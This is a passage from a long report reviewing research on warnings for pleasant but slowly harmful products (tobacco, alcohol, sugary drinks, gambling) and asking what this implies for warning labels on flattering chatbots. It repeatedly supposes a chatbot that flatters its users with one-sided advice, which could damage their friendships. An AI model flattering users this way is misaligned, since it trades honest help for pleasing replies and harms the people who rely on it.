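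Trying a product after reading a warning can also weaken the warning. Albarracín, Cohen and Kumkale had people read a message about an alcohol-like product that urged them either to avoid it or to use it in moderation. Half of them then tried the product. The two messages worked equally well among people who did not try it, but among those who did, people told to avoid the product had stronger intentions to use it again than people told to use it in moderation. The researchers explain this partly by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against a belief, which people can relieve by changing the belief. People who see a warning banner above a chat are about to use the product, so a strict message there could work less well than a mild one.

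### How little a harmless year proves

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing a user noticeable harm each month, independent of other months. The chance of getting through a year unharmed is 0.99^12, or about 0.89, so about 89% of users can truthfully say after a year that the product has never hurt them. After five years, about 55% can still say so.

Their experience is only weak evidence that the product is safe. Suppose a user starts out thinking it equally likely that the product is harmless and that it carries this 1% monthly risk. A year without harm is certain if the product is harmless and 89% likely if it carries the risk. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the user should lower his estimate of the chance that the product is dangerous from 50% to 0.89 / (1 + 0.89), or 47%.

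If a slow harm builds up without any event to mark it, a year with no event is equally certain whether or not the product is harmful. A user who began the year thinking there was a 50% chance that the product was harmful should therefore still think so. He has even less reason to be reassured than a user facing a sudden harm, but he may feel just as reassured, because neither he nor anyone else has had an incident.

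Hearing about other people's experiences can correct this when the harm is sudden. Among a hundred users of the first product, about eleven will have a bad story to tell by the end of the year. A slow harm may never produce a story that anyone connects with the product. A friendship can weaken for many reasons, and finding out that a chatbot contributed would require comparing many people who used one with many who did not.

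### Pleasure now, harm later

A user who estimates the harm correctly may still carry on, because the pleasure comes before the harm. Economists call this present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. David Laibson set out an influential model of it in 1997.

Suppose a flattering conversation gives a man 6 units of pleasure tonight but does him 10 units of harm later by damaging a friendship. At full value, the harm outweighs the pleasure, so he should skip it. But he counts anything in the future at half its value, so tonight the conversation looks like a gain of 1 (6 − 5), and he opens the app. When he thinks about next Friday's conversation, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so it looks like a loss of 2 (3 − 5), and he sincerely resolves to skip it. On Friday the pleasure is immediate, so the conversation looks like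 a gain of 1 again, and he changes his mind.

A warning that only confirms the harm of 10 does not change this calculation. A warning that raised his estimate above 12 would stop him, so information can help a person with present bias if he has been underestimating the harm. Barron's third experiment does not test this, because its losses were delayed by half an hour at most.

The example also assumes, generously, that the user can estimate the harm from one conversation. If it takes 200 flattering conversations to spoil a friendship, he couldn't detect the difference made by skipping tonight's, or any other night's. The philosopher Warren Quinn described an extreme version of this problem in 1990, the puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, and he receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one step. He can't feel the difference between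 one step and the next, so each increase looks worth taking, but he ends up in so much pain that he would return all the money to be back at zero.

One answer is to have people judge the risk of repeated use instead of a single use. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Slovic and colleagues told some people the chance of dying on a single car trip, about 1 in 3.5 million, and others the chance over a lifetime of driving, about 1 in 100. Those who heard the lifetime figure were more inclined to wear a belt. Each car trip is a separate risk, while flattery may do its damage gradually, but the same approach could work for both. A chatbot warning could describe the typical effects of a year of one-sided advice, if researchers had measured them.

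### Pleasant or merely familiar

Much of this evidence concerns familiar products that people do not particularly enjoy, such as children's cough syrup. Conzola, in *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness*, describes the familiarity effect as one of the most consistent findings in research on warnings. The more familiar people are with a product, the less likely they are to notice, read, remember or obey its warnings. If familiarity explains the whole effect, flattery adds nothing to how safe a chatbot seems, and a dull but reliable chatbot would lower users' guard as much as a flattering one.

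Barron's experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the risky button was both safe in practice and better paid. A cleaner test would randomly assign people a flattering or a candid chatbot, have everyone hold the same number of conversations, and ask after each one how risky the chatbot seems. Perceived risk should fall at the same rate in both groups if only familiarity matters, but faster with the flattering chatbot if pleasure matters too, perhaps from the first conversation, before anyone is familiar with it. The researchers would need to fix or record actual use, since Conzola notes that people's ratings of how familiar a product feels do not closely track how much they have used it.

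Whether familiarity or enjoyment lowers perceived risk would affect what a designer should do. If familiarity does, a warning during a user's first conversations could reach them before it develops, although it would be too late for people who already use chatbots every day. If enjoyment itself lowers perceived risk, even a new user who has read the warning banner may start to discount it after one flattering reply.

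## Warnings on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks

Smokers enjoy smoking, and it harms them over decades. If warnings cannot protect people from pleasant, slow hazards, they should have failed on cigarettes, which have carried warnings in the United States since 1966. Alcohol and sugary drinks pose a similar problem. Researchers have tested warnings on all three, sometimes by tracking what people later smoked or bought.

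### What smokers believe

The argument about sycophantic AI assumes that people underestimate the danger of a hazard like this. In *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990), the economist W. Kip Viscusi found the opposite for smoking. He used a national survey that asked 3,119 people how many of 100 cigarette smokers would get lung cancer because they smoke. Smokers said 37 on average, according to *Up in Smoke* (1993), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, while the US surgeon general put the risk between 5% and 10%. Viscusi also asked how many of 100 smokers would die from any illness caused by smoking. Smokers said 47, while the evidence available in 1991 supported a figure between 18 and 36.

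On this account, most smokers resemble Carla, who knows the risk and accepts it. But later evidence weakened the second comparison. A long-running study of British doctors showed that smoking kills about half of those who never quit, so 47 was close to the truth for lifelong smokers.

Whether people seem to overestimate or underestimate the risk of smoking also depends on how researchers score their answers. Suppose someone thinks that 30 of 100 smokers and 10 of 100 non-smokers will get lung cancer. That person overestimates the difference between the groups but thinks smoking only triples the risk, when the true increase is more than tenfold. Stanford News' *Many Americans still underestimate the risks of smoking, Stanford scholars say* reports that most Americans make both errors.

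Paul Slovic, who helped to develop the affect heuristic, objected that a good estimate of lifetime risk is not enough, because people smoke one cigarette at a time. A teenager can believe that smoking kills, think the next cigarette is harmless, and plan to stop before the damage builds up, underestimating how addictive smoking is. In a 2001 book based on a survey of several thousand young people and adults, Slovic argued that young smokers give little or no thought to health risks or addiction. Most adult smokers in the survey said they would not start again if they had the choice, so they seem more like Ben, who wants to stop and can't.

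Viscusi and Slovic could both be right, because they asked about different things. A chatbot user might likewise agree that years of flattery are bad for people but see nothing wrong with a single flattering reply.

### Three trials of graphic warnings

For *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) recruited 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. Participants brought in their own cigarettes every week for four weeks, and staff stuck labels on the packs. Half the smokers got one of the existing text warnings on the side of the pack. The others got a picture showing a harm of smoking, with new text, on the top half of the front and back.

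*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months they bought cigarettes through the researchers' website. Some received ordinary US packs, some drab packs without branding, and some packs with Australian warning photographs, such as a gangrenous foot.

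The third trial tested warnings for little cigars and cigarillos, which many people think are safer than cigarettes. In *Little Cigar and Cigarillo Graphic Health Warnings and Quitting Behaviors*, Goldstein, Jarman and colleagues (2025) emailed surveys to 1,029 adult users over three weeks. One group saw images of packs with new graphic warnings, another saw packs with the FDA's text warnings, and a third saw no packs.

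| Trial | Beliefs and concerns about harm | Thoughts and intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues, pictures v text | Perceived likelihood of harm: 3.4 v 3.4 out of 5 | Intention to quit: 2.7 v 2.5 out of 4 | Tried to quit: 40% v 34%. No smoking in the last week: 5.7% v 3.8% |
| Strong and colleagues, graphic v ordinary packs | Thoughts about health effects rose in both groups, somewhat more with graphic packs | Peak rise in thoughts of quitting: 0.60 v 0.34 on a 4-point scale | No smoking for 30 days: 5.5% v 4.7%. Change in cigarettes a day: −2.2 v −2.0 |
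| Goldstein and colleagues, graphic v text v no warning | Not reported | Intention to quit: 2.9 v 2.5 v 2.6 out of 4 | Tried to quit in the last week: about 40% v 30% v 30% |

In the first trial, pictures led about six more smokers in every hundred to try to quit, and by the end about two more in every hundred had gone a week without smoking. This effect is modest for individual smokers but adds up to a large one across a country. However, the smokers reported their own behaviour and may have guessed what the researchers hoped for. The pictorial warnings were also bigger and on the front of the pack, so the trial can't separate the effect of the picture from the effects of the warning's size and position.

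In Strong and colleagues' trial, graphic packs changed what smokers thought but not how much they smoked. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, confirmed that the groups smoked about the same amount. However, the trial had fewer than 120 people in two of its three groups, and many participants bought half or more of their cigarettes elsewhere. Its estimate of the effect on the odds of quitting ranged from a fall of two-thirds to almost a fourfold rise, so it could not rule out the 53% rise found in the larger trial. Another small trial, *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, gave 184 Marlboro smokers packs with graphic or text warnings and also found no difference in how much they smoked.

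Strong and colleagues found that smokers with graphic packs came to rate their cigarettes as less tasty and satisfying, by almost half a standard deviation compared with smokers using ordinary packs. Removing the branding alone had no such effect. This finding matters more for pleasant hazards than the study's headline result, because it suggests that a warning may be able to reduce the enjoyment that makes a hazard attractive. However, Brewer and colleagues found no change in what smokers thought they got out of smoking.

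In the cigarillo trial, the people who saw graphic warnings were already more likely to have tried to quit in the week before the study (24%, against 16% of those who saw no warning), which complicates the comparison. Their quit attempts increased significantly more than those of the text group, but not more than those of the group with no warning. They did skip cigarillos more often than either group. The text warnings did no better than no warning on any of these measures. That is discouraging for anyone planning a text banner, though most participants had already seen those warnings many times on real packs.

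### Why pictures do better than words

*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments, with 33,613 participants, that compared pictorial with text warnings. Pictorial warnings attracted more attention (by 0.79 standard deviations) and produced stronger negative emotions and intentions to quit (both by 0.54). They did not help people remember the text. Only one experiment measured smoking, and nearly all the others questioned people straight after a brief look at a warning, often on a screen.

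Many of these experiments relied on perceived message effectiveness, which is people's own rating of how much a warning would discourage them. The results depend heavily on how researchers collect the ratings. When the same people rated both kinds of warning, pictures scored 1.37 standard deviations higher, but the gap was only 0.51 when each person saw one kind, and smokers in a shop do not see the two side by side. Experiments also disagree about whether pictures change people's intentions. Romer, Peters and colleagues (2013) argue in *Desire versus Efficacy in Smokers’ Paradoxical Reactions to Pictorial Health Warnings* that pictures upset smokers and make them think about quitting without changing whether they intend to quit. They tested an explanation for this on 3,297 smokers.

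An obvious explanation for the advantage of pictures is that they show smokers a harm that is hard to imagine. Lung cancer takes decades to develop and involves no accident to picture. With a photograph on the pack, smokers don't have to form the image themselves, unlike the students who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver.

Smokers who saw pictures of a disease did not raise their estimates of the risk. This suggests that pictures don't work by making the disease easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. Across the experiments that Noar and colleagues pooled, pictures changed the perceived likelihood of harm by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. In the four-week trial, the average estimate was 3.4 out of 5 in both groups, so it had room to rise.

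Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, went back to that trial to see which other changes could account for the extra quit attempts. They found that attention, unpleasant feelings, conversations about the warnings and thinking about the harms all helped explain the increase, but risk perception did not. Smokers who saw pictures also avoided the warnings more, and those who avoided them made more attempts to quit, as in Cho and colleagues' survey of smokers in four countries. The marketing researcher Jeremy Kees and colleagues similarly found that highly graphic pictures made smokers remember less of the text but strengthened their intentions to quit by frightening them.

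These analyses are weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the researchers randomly assigned only the warnings, not the feelings. Still, they support the simpler explanation that pictures attract attention and arouse emotion.

Imagining the harm may still matter in a different way. Brewer and colleagues conclude that pictures kept the message vivid in smokers' minds. A man might think that 37 smokers in 100 get lung cancer both before and after he sees a photograph of a diseased lung, but afterwards he thinks of the lung when he reaches for a cigarette. Pictures might also change how bad a disease seems without changing how likely it seems. Noar and colleagues found only one experiment that measured perceived severity, and it showed a large effect. A better test would compare a photograph of a diseased lung with an equally disgusting one unrelated to smoking, such as rotting meat.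 If only attention and disgust matter, both should work.

Whichever explanation is right, these results weaken the first premise of the argument about AI, that warnings work by making people expect a bad outcome. Picture warnings led more people to try to quit than text warnings did, without raising their expectation of harm. Because the results only compare pictures with text, the premise could still hold for the first text warnings of the 1960s, which reached many people who knew much less about the harms of smoking.

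A label can also motivate smokers to quit without showing any harm. Sawyer, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of presenting evidence of the mental vs physical*, showed 631 smokers labels about the mental health benefits of quitting, labels about the physical benefits, or blank labels. The mental health labels raised motivation to stop slightly more than the blank labels did, and about as much as the physical health labels. The researchers measured smokers' motivation immediately afterwards and did not track their later smoking.

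### Alcohol and cancer

In November 2017, the government liquor store in Whitehorse, the capital of Canada's Yukon territory, began putting bright stickers on its bottles and cans. One sticker said that alcohol can cause cancer, and another gave guidelines for low-risk drinking. Alcohol industry groups objected, and the territory stopped after a month because it was worried about the cost of a lawsuit. It resumed the following April with the guidelines and a sticker about standard drinks, but without the cancer warning, and stopped applying stickers at the end of July.

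Erin Hobin and colleagues surveyed drinkers in Whitehorse, where alcohol had carried a cancer warning, and in Yellowknife, where it had not. Two months after the warning ended, the share who could recall it without prompting had risen by 24 percentage points in Whitehorse and by less than one point in Yellowknife. But the share who knew that alcohol can cause cancer had risen by about 12 points in both cities, perhaps because news coverage of the dispute informed people in both.

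Jinhui Zhao and colleagues compared alcohol sales in Whitehorse with trends before the stickers and with sales in nearby areas. They estimated that sales per person fell by about 6% while the stickers were in use. Sales of labelled products fell by about 7%, and sales of the few unlabelled products rose by about 7%. The overall fall is large for a sticker, since pooled studies of alcohol prices imply that a government would need to raise prices by more than 10% to achieve it. Only one town received the stickers, so something else that happened there could explain part of the fall. The cancer warning can't explain much of it because it was in use for only a month. Neither team's analysis measured intentions to drink less.

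Cancer warnings on alcohol have made slow progress. Ireland adopted rules in 2023 that would require alcohol containers to state a direct link between alcohol and fatal cancers, but in 2025 the government postponed them from May 2026 to September 2028, citing uncertainty over trade. American containers have carried a warning about pregnancy, driving and unspecified "health problems" since 1989. In January 2025 the surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, called for the warning to mention cancer and pointed out that fewer than half of Americans knew of the link. The wording is set by statute, so changing it requires an act of Congress.

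Cannabis is closer to a chatbot in that many people use it for comfort. *Perceptions of cannabis warnings and recommendations for improvement* (Ranney, Clark and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 36 American users, more than half of whom used cannabis at least partly for problems such as anxiety, pain or poor sleep. Most could not recall any specific warning, which is unsurprising because some warnings run to over a hundred words in tiny print on the back of the pack. Participants wanted warnings to teach safe use, such as telling a beginner not to eat four gummies at once, and objected to exaggeration. Focus groups with 36 volunteers cannot show what would change behaviour, but the participants' preferences make sense for any product that people have a good reason to keep using.

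### Sugary drinks and the strength of a habit

In 2020 Anna Grummon and Marissa Hall pooled 23 experiments on sugary drink warnings, with about 16,000 participants. Compared with no warning or a neutral label, warnings made people think the drinks were less healthy and disease was slightly more likely, by 0.15 standard deviations. They also weakened intentions to buy the drinks and reduced both hypothetical and real purchases, though the effects were mostly small. The cigarette experiments found no such change in how likely people thought the harm was. People may have had more to learn about soft drinks, but the cigarette experiments also compared one warning with another.

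Some of the evidence comes from real purchases. In one cafeteria, graphic warnings cut the sugary share of drinks bought from 21.4% to 18.2%, mostly because people chose water instead. Text warnings made no difference. In another experiment, Hall and colleagues found that pictorial warnings made parents 17 percentage points less likely to choose a sugary drink for their child.

Warnings may also affect people differently depending on how often they already use a product. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How does habit strength affect reactions to warning labels?*, asked 1,200 people in five Chinese cities to make hypothetical choices between fizzy drinks, mineral water and buying nothing. Some saw a label on the sugary drinks saying that frequent consumption can cause obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The label made people less likely to choose sugary drinks overall, but when the researchers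 grouped people by habit, the effect was significant only among the 675 who had fizzy drinks one to six times a week.

The 424 people who rarely had sugary drinks did not respond to the labels, perhaps because they had little to change and already liked mineral water at least as much. There were only 101 daily drinkers, and their result is much less clear. The estimated effect was more than half as large as in the middle group, but the true effect could have been zero or much larger. Ding and colleagues conclude that labels do not influence people with strong habits, but their data are too limited to show this.

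Among the moderate drinkers, the label had much less effect on those who believed that sugary drinks are good for health, the people who most need the information. A chatbot user who believes that constant agreement is good for him might be just as hard to reach. The study did not measure whether people learned anything from the label, and survey choices are closer to intentions than to purchases.

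### Taxes, bans and fading warnings

Smoking among American adults has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to around 11% in recent surveys. Over the same decades, governments raised tobacco taxes, took cigarette advertisements off television and banned smoking in offices and restaurants, and smoking became much less respectable, so nobody can say how much of the decline the warnings caused. National studies of graphic warnings have also had conflicting results. Strong and colleagues cite one that linked them to less smoking in Canada and another, covering 60 countries, that found no link.

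The effect of food labels is also hard to isolate. Chile began requiring black "high in sugar" labels in 2016, and purchases of the labelled drinks fell by roughly a quarter. But the same law restricted advertising to children and banned sales of these products in schools, and some companies cut the sugar in their drinks to avoid the label.

Randomised trials avoid these confounds but last only weeks or months, so they can miss how warnings lose their effect over time. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* (Pang, Saleme and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study of smokers in several countries in which both graphic and text warnings became less effective, though Canada's pictorial warnings kept their effect better than Britain's text warnings. Smokers can also dismiss a warning from the start. For *Responses to textual and pictorial cigarette pack health warnings*,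 Mayerl, Stolz and Freidl (2018) surveyed 500 smokers and ex-smokers in Austria after pictures appeared on packs there. They found only weak effects on decisions to quit or cut down, largely because smokers denied the harm.

### What a chatbot lacks

The tobacco trials show that warnings can work even when a product is pleasant and its harms are slow to appear. Whether the same methods would work for a chatbot depends on how much those methods rely on features of cigarettes that chatbots lack.

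Tobacco warnings have the advantage of appearing on the pack. Noar and colleagues estimate that a pack-a-day smoker may see them 7,300 times a year, and a large picture also covers some of the branding that makes the pack attractive. Other people see the warnings too. In Brewer and colleagues' trial, smokers with pictures on their packs talked about the warnings 1.8 times a week, compared with 1.2 times for those with text. A chatbot's screen has plenty of room for a warning and could show a different one each day, but people usually look at it alone.

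Cigarettes and drinks also come in doses, so someone who wants to cut down can skip a cigarette, put one out early or order water. An AI system's flattery can't be separated out this way because it is mixed in with useful advice, and a user who asks ten questions in an evening may not know which answers were flattering. He could limit his conversations instead, but if he gave up half of them, he would lose good answers along with the bad.

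The third difference is the evidence of harm. Decades of research support the statement that smoking causes lung cancer, so a government can print it next to a photograph. A designer could find a photograph for a chatbot warning, but does not yet have comparable evidence to support a caption.

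## Safer-gambling messages

Gambling resembles chatbot use more closely than smoking does. Many people gamble alone on a phone, and they enjoy the same risk that harms them, because having money at stake makes a bet exciting.

Gamblers usually lose money in small steps. Suppose a game pays double or nothing on each £1 bet, and players lose 5p a bet on average. After ten bets, nearly a third of players are ahead, but after 500 bets only about one in eight is. Many players have had a pleasant evening that seems to show the game costs little.

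The seller also depends on heavy use. In *Gambling Harm* (September 2026), the House of Lords Liaison Committee called the British industry "particularly reliant" on a small share of higher-spending customers. Not all of those customers are in trouble. In evidence to the committee, Vaughan Lewis, a consultant to the industry's trade body, put the threshold for the top 5% at around £100 a month (*Social and economic impact of the gambling industry*, 2026). Still, gambling companies would lose money if a message persuaded heavy gamblers to cut down, and for years British gambling companies wrote the messages themselves.

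The comparison between gambling and chatbot use has one large flaw. Gambling losses leave a record, so a gambler can find out exactly how much he lost last year, but nobody can send a chatbot user a statement of how much flattery he received or how it affected his friendships.

### "When the fun stops, stop"

In 2014 William Hill, Ladbrokes, Coral and Paddy Power set up the Senet Group in response to public concern about gambling and its advertising. Its main campaign used the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" (van Schalkwyk et al., *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, 2021). The slogan appeared in betting shop windows, on websites and eventually in about 40% of British gambling adverts.

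Critics noticed that the design printed "FUN" in capitals, larger than any other word. *Sludge, dark patterns and dark nudges*, a 2025 review of deceptive design on gambling sites, classes the slogan as a "dark nudge", a design feature that leaves people worse off. Its argument rests on the affect heuristic, by which a message that presents gambling as fun may also make it feel harmless. The advice also makes the end of enjoyment the signal to stop, so it gives a man who is losing his rent but still feels excited no reason to stop.

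*Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised online experiments that tested the slogan. In the first, 506 people who had bet on football before were offered nine 10p bets on the FA Cup final and could take each bet or keep the money. People who saw the slogan took 41.3% of the bets, compared with 37.8% for those who did not. The difference was in the wrong direction for a safety message, but it was not statistically significant.

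The industry objected that the stakes were too small, that participants were not gambling with their own money, and that the researchers had left out the logos that normally accompany the slogan. In response, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues gave participants a £3 bonus, which they could keep or gamble, for a task they had already completed, and copied an updated version of the message from an industry website (*No credible evidence that UK safer gambling messages reduce gambling*, 2020).

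In the second experiment, 1,500 people could play a commercial roulette game that showed a yellow version of the slogan, a black-and-white version or no slogan. The yellow group bet 3.64% more of the money available to them than the group with no slogan (95% interval 0% to 7.27%). The third experiment used football again, with about 1,000 people, and found no credible difference.

These results are good evidence that the slogan does not make people bet much less while they are looking at it. They are weak evidence that it makes people bet more, since only one of several comparisons showed a clear increase, and only barely. They cannot settle the argument about the large "FUN" because nobody saw a version with a different word enlarged. A single session with £3 is also very different from a year of betting. A slogan repeated for years might change how people think about gambling without affecting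 how they play on any one evening.

### New slogans in Britain and Australia

British gambling companies switched to the message "Take time to think" in 2021. In *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues tested it on roulette players, including as a pop-up, and found no credible effect on any of four measures of gambling.

In *Lower-risk gambling guidelines* (2022), the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a British government unit, compared the new slogan with a set of low-risk gambling guidelines and a tobacco-style warning. Each of 2,034 frequent gamblers saw one of the three messages and said what they would do. The messages made no difference to how much money people planned to spend, though more of those who saw the slogan said they would spend less time gambling. The tobacco-style warning did better than the slogan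 when people predicted how *others* would respond. This looks like the third-person effect again, and is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask which warning is the most powerful.

By 2024 the charity GambleAware wanted the slogan replaced with stronger health warnings (SBC News, 2024). A later trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (2025), with 4,532 British adults, found that messages meant to normalise protective steps raised the share of people who said they intended to take one from 21.1% to 24.5%, though they did not have to act on that intention. The government has since said that independently developed messages will replace the industry's own, in an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*.

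In 2023, Australia replaced "Gamble responsibly" with seven taglines that bookmakers must use in rotation, including "Chances are you're about to lose" and "What are you prepared to lose today? Set a deposit limit." The government chose them based on people's ratings, and the deposit-limit line was again among the best rated in a later survey. Newall and his colleagues have compared other taglines with new alternatives in two papers. *99% of gamblers lose in the long run* covers warnings about losing, and *Positive emotional harm prevention (safer) gambling messages* covers cheerful messages about the benefits of not gambling.

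Ratings like these can help a government choose which seven taglines to use, but they don't measure whether Australians now bet less. That would be hard to find out because the rules cover the whole country, leaving no group of gamblers without the taglines for comparison. Gaudett, Pellizzari and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on such messages in *Evaluating the effectiveness of responsible gambling messages* and found only limited evidence that the messages improve beliefs or behaviour.

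### Stating the cost

A statistical message gives gamblers a number and leaves the decision to them, whereas a slogan urges restraint without giving a reason. Many slot machines and online casino games already carry a statistical message, usually in a form such as "This game has an average percentage payout of 95%". The industry calls this figure the return to player. A message could state the same fact as the house edge: "This game keeps 5% of all money bet on average".

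Suppose a woman makes 500 bets of £1. On average, the game pays back £475 of the £500 she stakes and keeps £25. Both wordings describe this game exactly. The "95%" applies to every bet, including bets she makes with her winnings, but it is easy to misread as a promise about the money she brought with her. If she starts with £20, she may expect to go home with about £19. If she keeps betting £1 at a time until she has no money left, she will make 400 bets on average and go home with nothing.

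In two online experiments published in 2020, Newall and two colleagues compared the two wordings for a game that keeps 10% of the money bet. In the first, gamblers who read the house-edge version thought they were less likely to win than those who read the return-to-player version. In the second, 66.5% of gamblers understood the house-edge version, compared with 45.6% for the return-to-player version. In 2022, Newall and another group reported that house-edge information also led people to spend less in a simulated game.

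So wording can matter a good deal when it corrects a mistake about a number. But even the better label left a third of gamblers confused, and it gives an average, which an individual can easily dismiss. After 500 bets on the double-or-nothing game, one player in eight has been lucky enough for the label to seem wrong.

A message about the player's own losses is harder to dismiss. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) had 45 casual gamblers play digital roulette with play money, and rigged the game so that everyone lost overall. Messages showing how much the player had spent reduced later bets, while generic warnings did no better than control messages. This was only a pilot, with about 15 people in each group, but a much larger trial had a similar result. The Behavioural Insights Team (2026) found that activity statements,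 which summarise a player's own gambling, reduced gambling in a simulation with more than 5,000 participants.

### Interrupting the game

McGivern's messages also interrupted play, and a gambler had to deal with them before continuing. People do notice such pop-ups. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students playing gambling machines, in which 83% later recalled a pop-up's content without prompting, compared with 15.6% for a static sign.

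*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies. Pop-ups improved gambling behaviour by about 0.5 standard deviations and beliefs about gambling, such as whether a player can influence a random game, by about 0.4. These effects are moderate and larger than most in research on warnings. But the results varied a lot between studies and mostly cover the short term.

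Changing people's beliefs does not always change their behaviour. In one experiment in the *Critical Review*, 40 students played video lottery machines in a simulated bar and were given either messages correcting false beliefs or plain pauses in play. The messages reduced mistaken thinking more than the pauses did, but the two groups gambled about the same.

On a real gambling site, pop-up messages led few players to stop. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* compared two messages for people who had just played 1,000 slot games in a row. The first only told them how many games they had played. The operator later replaced it with one that added that few people play that long and that playing on does not improve the chance of winning. The share of players who stopped at once rose from 0.67% to 1.39% with the new message. That increase is equivalent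 to about 0.4 standard deviations, close to the pooled figures, but it amounts to fewer than one extra player in every hundred.

This audience may have been the hardest to persuade, since a paragraph is unlikely to stop anyone who plays 1,000 games in a row. But these players are also the people a safety message most needs to reach.

Pop-ups work better when they remind people of a decision they have already made. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* cites laboratory experiments in which players were more likely to keep to a spending limit if a message told them when they had reached it. A gambler like Ben, who wants to stop but finds it hard, can argue with a company's advice more easily than with a limit he set himself.

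### Whose job it is to prevent harm

Grainne Hurst, who runs the gambling industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, told the Lords committee that preventing harm is a "shared duty" and that 20% of operators' advertising messages are about safer gambling. Lewis argued that most gamblers come to no harm, that measures aimed at the whole population treat them as if they did, and that removing individual responsibility would have consequences for other industries. On this view, messages are attractive because they reach everyone without forbidding anything. A gambler like Carla, who knows what her hobby costs and is happy to pay, can read them and keep gambling.

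The government accepts part of this case. Its gambling minister, Fiona Twycross, told the same inquiry that before legislating she wanted clearer evidence that advertising causes harm. In November 2026 the government rejected the committee's call for a ban on gambling adverts. Bjoerck (2026), in *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban*, reports the government's view that a ban would not target the people most at risk and could make it harder to tell licensed companies from illegal ones.

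The more serious charge, made by public health researchers, is that slogans move responsibility from the seller to the player. "When the fun stops, stop" implies that harm happens when somebody fails to stop, and it draws attention away from the game's speed and its designers. The slogan's origin supports the charge, since companies under public pressure paid for it and hired an advertising agency that also had gambling clients. This is evidence about motives and framing, but it is much harder to establish whether the slogan delayed stricter laws.

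A message can also blame the seller. *‘Odds Are’* describes posters that Greater Manchester's combined authority launched in 2022 with the line "Odds are: they win". People who had suffered gambling harm helped to write them, and some thought that an attack on the industry might have changed their own behaviour. Nobody has measured whether the posters changed anyone else's. The evidence is better for a video by Jamie Torrance and colleagues that explained the tactics in gambling adverts. A month after watching it, people knew more about those tactics and had taken up fewer "free bets". This fits Sandman's account of radon, in which people began to care once they had someone to blame.

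### Limits and slower games

A deposit limit caps how much money a gambler can pay into an account over a day, week or month. Once the gambler reaches the limit, the site refuses further payments, whatever the gambler feels by then. But if the limit is voluntary, somebody still has to persuade the gambler to set one. In a randomised trial, Robert Heirene and Sally Gainsbury sent messages encouraging thousands of customers of Australian betting sites to set a limit. Fewer than 1% did, though this was several times the rate among customers who received no message, and those who set limits went on to bet less.

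People who choose a limit may already have decided to cut down, so the limit is not necessarily the cause of their lower spending. A trial in Finland by Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning online gamblers to receive either a prompt to set a deposit limit of any size or no prompt. The prompted group lost as much money as the others. Gamblers can satisfy such a prompt by setting a limit far above what they normally spend.

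Self-exclusion is stricter. About half a million people have joined Gamstop, a British register that bars them from every licensed gambling site for between six months and five years. They need willpower only for the few minutes it takes to sign up. Some of them move to illegal sites, which do not check the register.

Changing the game itself requires no decision from the player. Britain has required at least 2.5 seconds between spins on online slots since 2021. At £1 a spin and a 5% house edge, non-stop play at that speed costs £72 an hour on average. A five-second gap would halve this to £36, even for players who had read nothing about the odds. In 2025 Britain also capped online slot stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25, a measure described in a House of Lords Library briefing on gambling regulation.

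Players could undo the saving by playing for longer. Newall and his colleagues tested a limit on the speed of play in another online roulette experiment in 2022 and found that it reduced how much people gambled. By contrast, similar participants playing a similar game did not bet less in their experiments on slogans. Norway went much further and removed its slot machines in 2007. Surveys before and after found that people who had used the machines gambled less and had fewer problems after the removal.

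A forced break can make people want to keep playing. Alex Blaszczynski and colleagues made some students take a break from a computer blackjack game, and those who had to wait eight minutes craved the game more than those who played straight through. This may happen when a break gives people nothing to think about except the next hand.

Poor wording, poor timing and the lack of an enforced limit each help explain why gambling messages have worked poorly. Better wording helps people understand what gambling costs them, so the slogans were poor even as information. Good timing helps people notice a message, but "Take time to think" had no effect even as a pop-up, so a pop-up also needs to show something worth reading, such as the player's own losses. Improving the wording or timing doesn't do much for someone who has played 1,000 games and wants to play another. The missing limit probably matters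 most for that person, but no trial has yet compared a good message, a well-timed one and an enforced limit among the same gamblers.

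## Warning labels on social media

Chatbots have more in common with social media than with cigarettes or slot machines. Social media is usually free, people enjoy it, and any harm it does builds up over months rather than happening in a single accident. Four American states have passed laws requiring warnings on social media, and the lawsuits over those laws suggest how a chatbot warning might fare in court.

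### From an essay to four state laws

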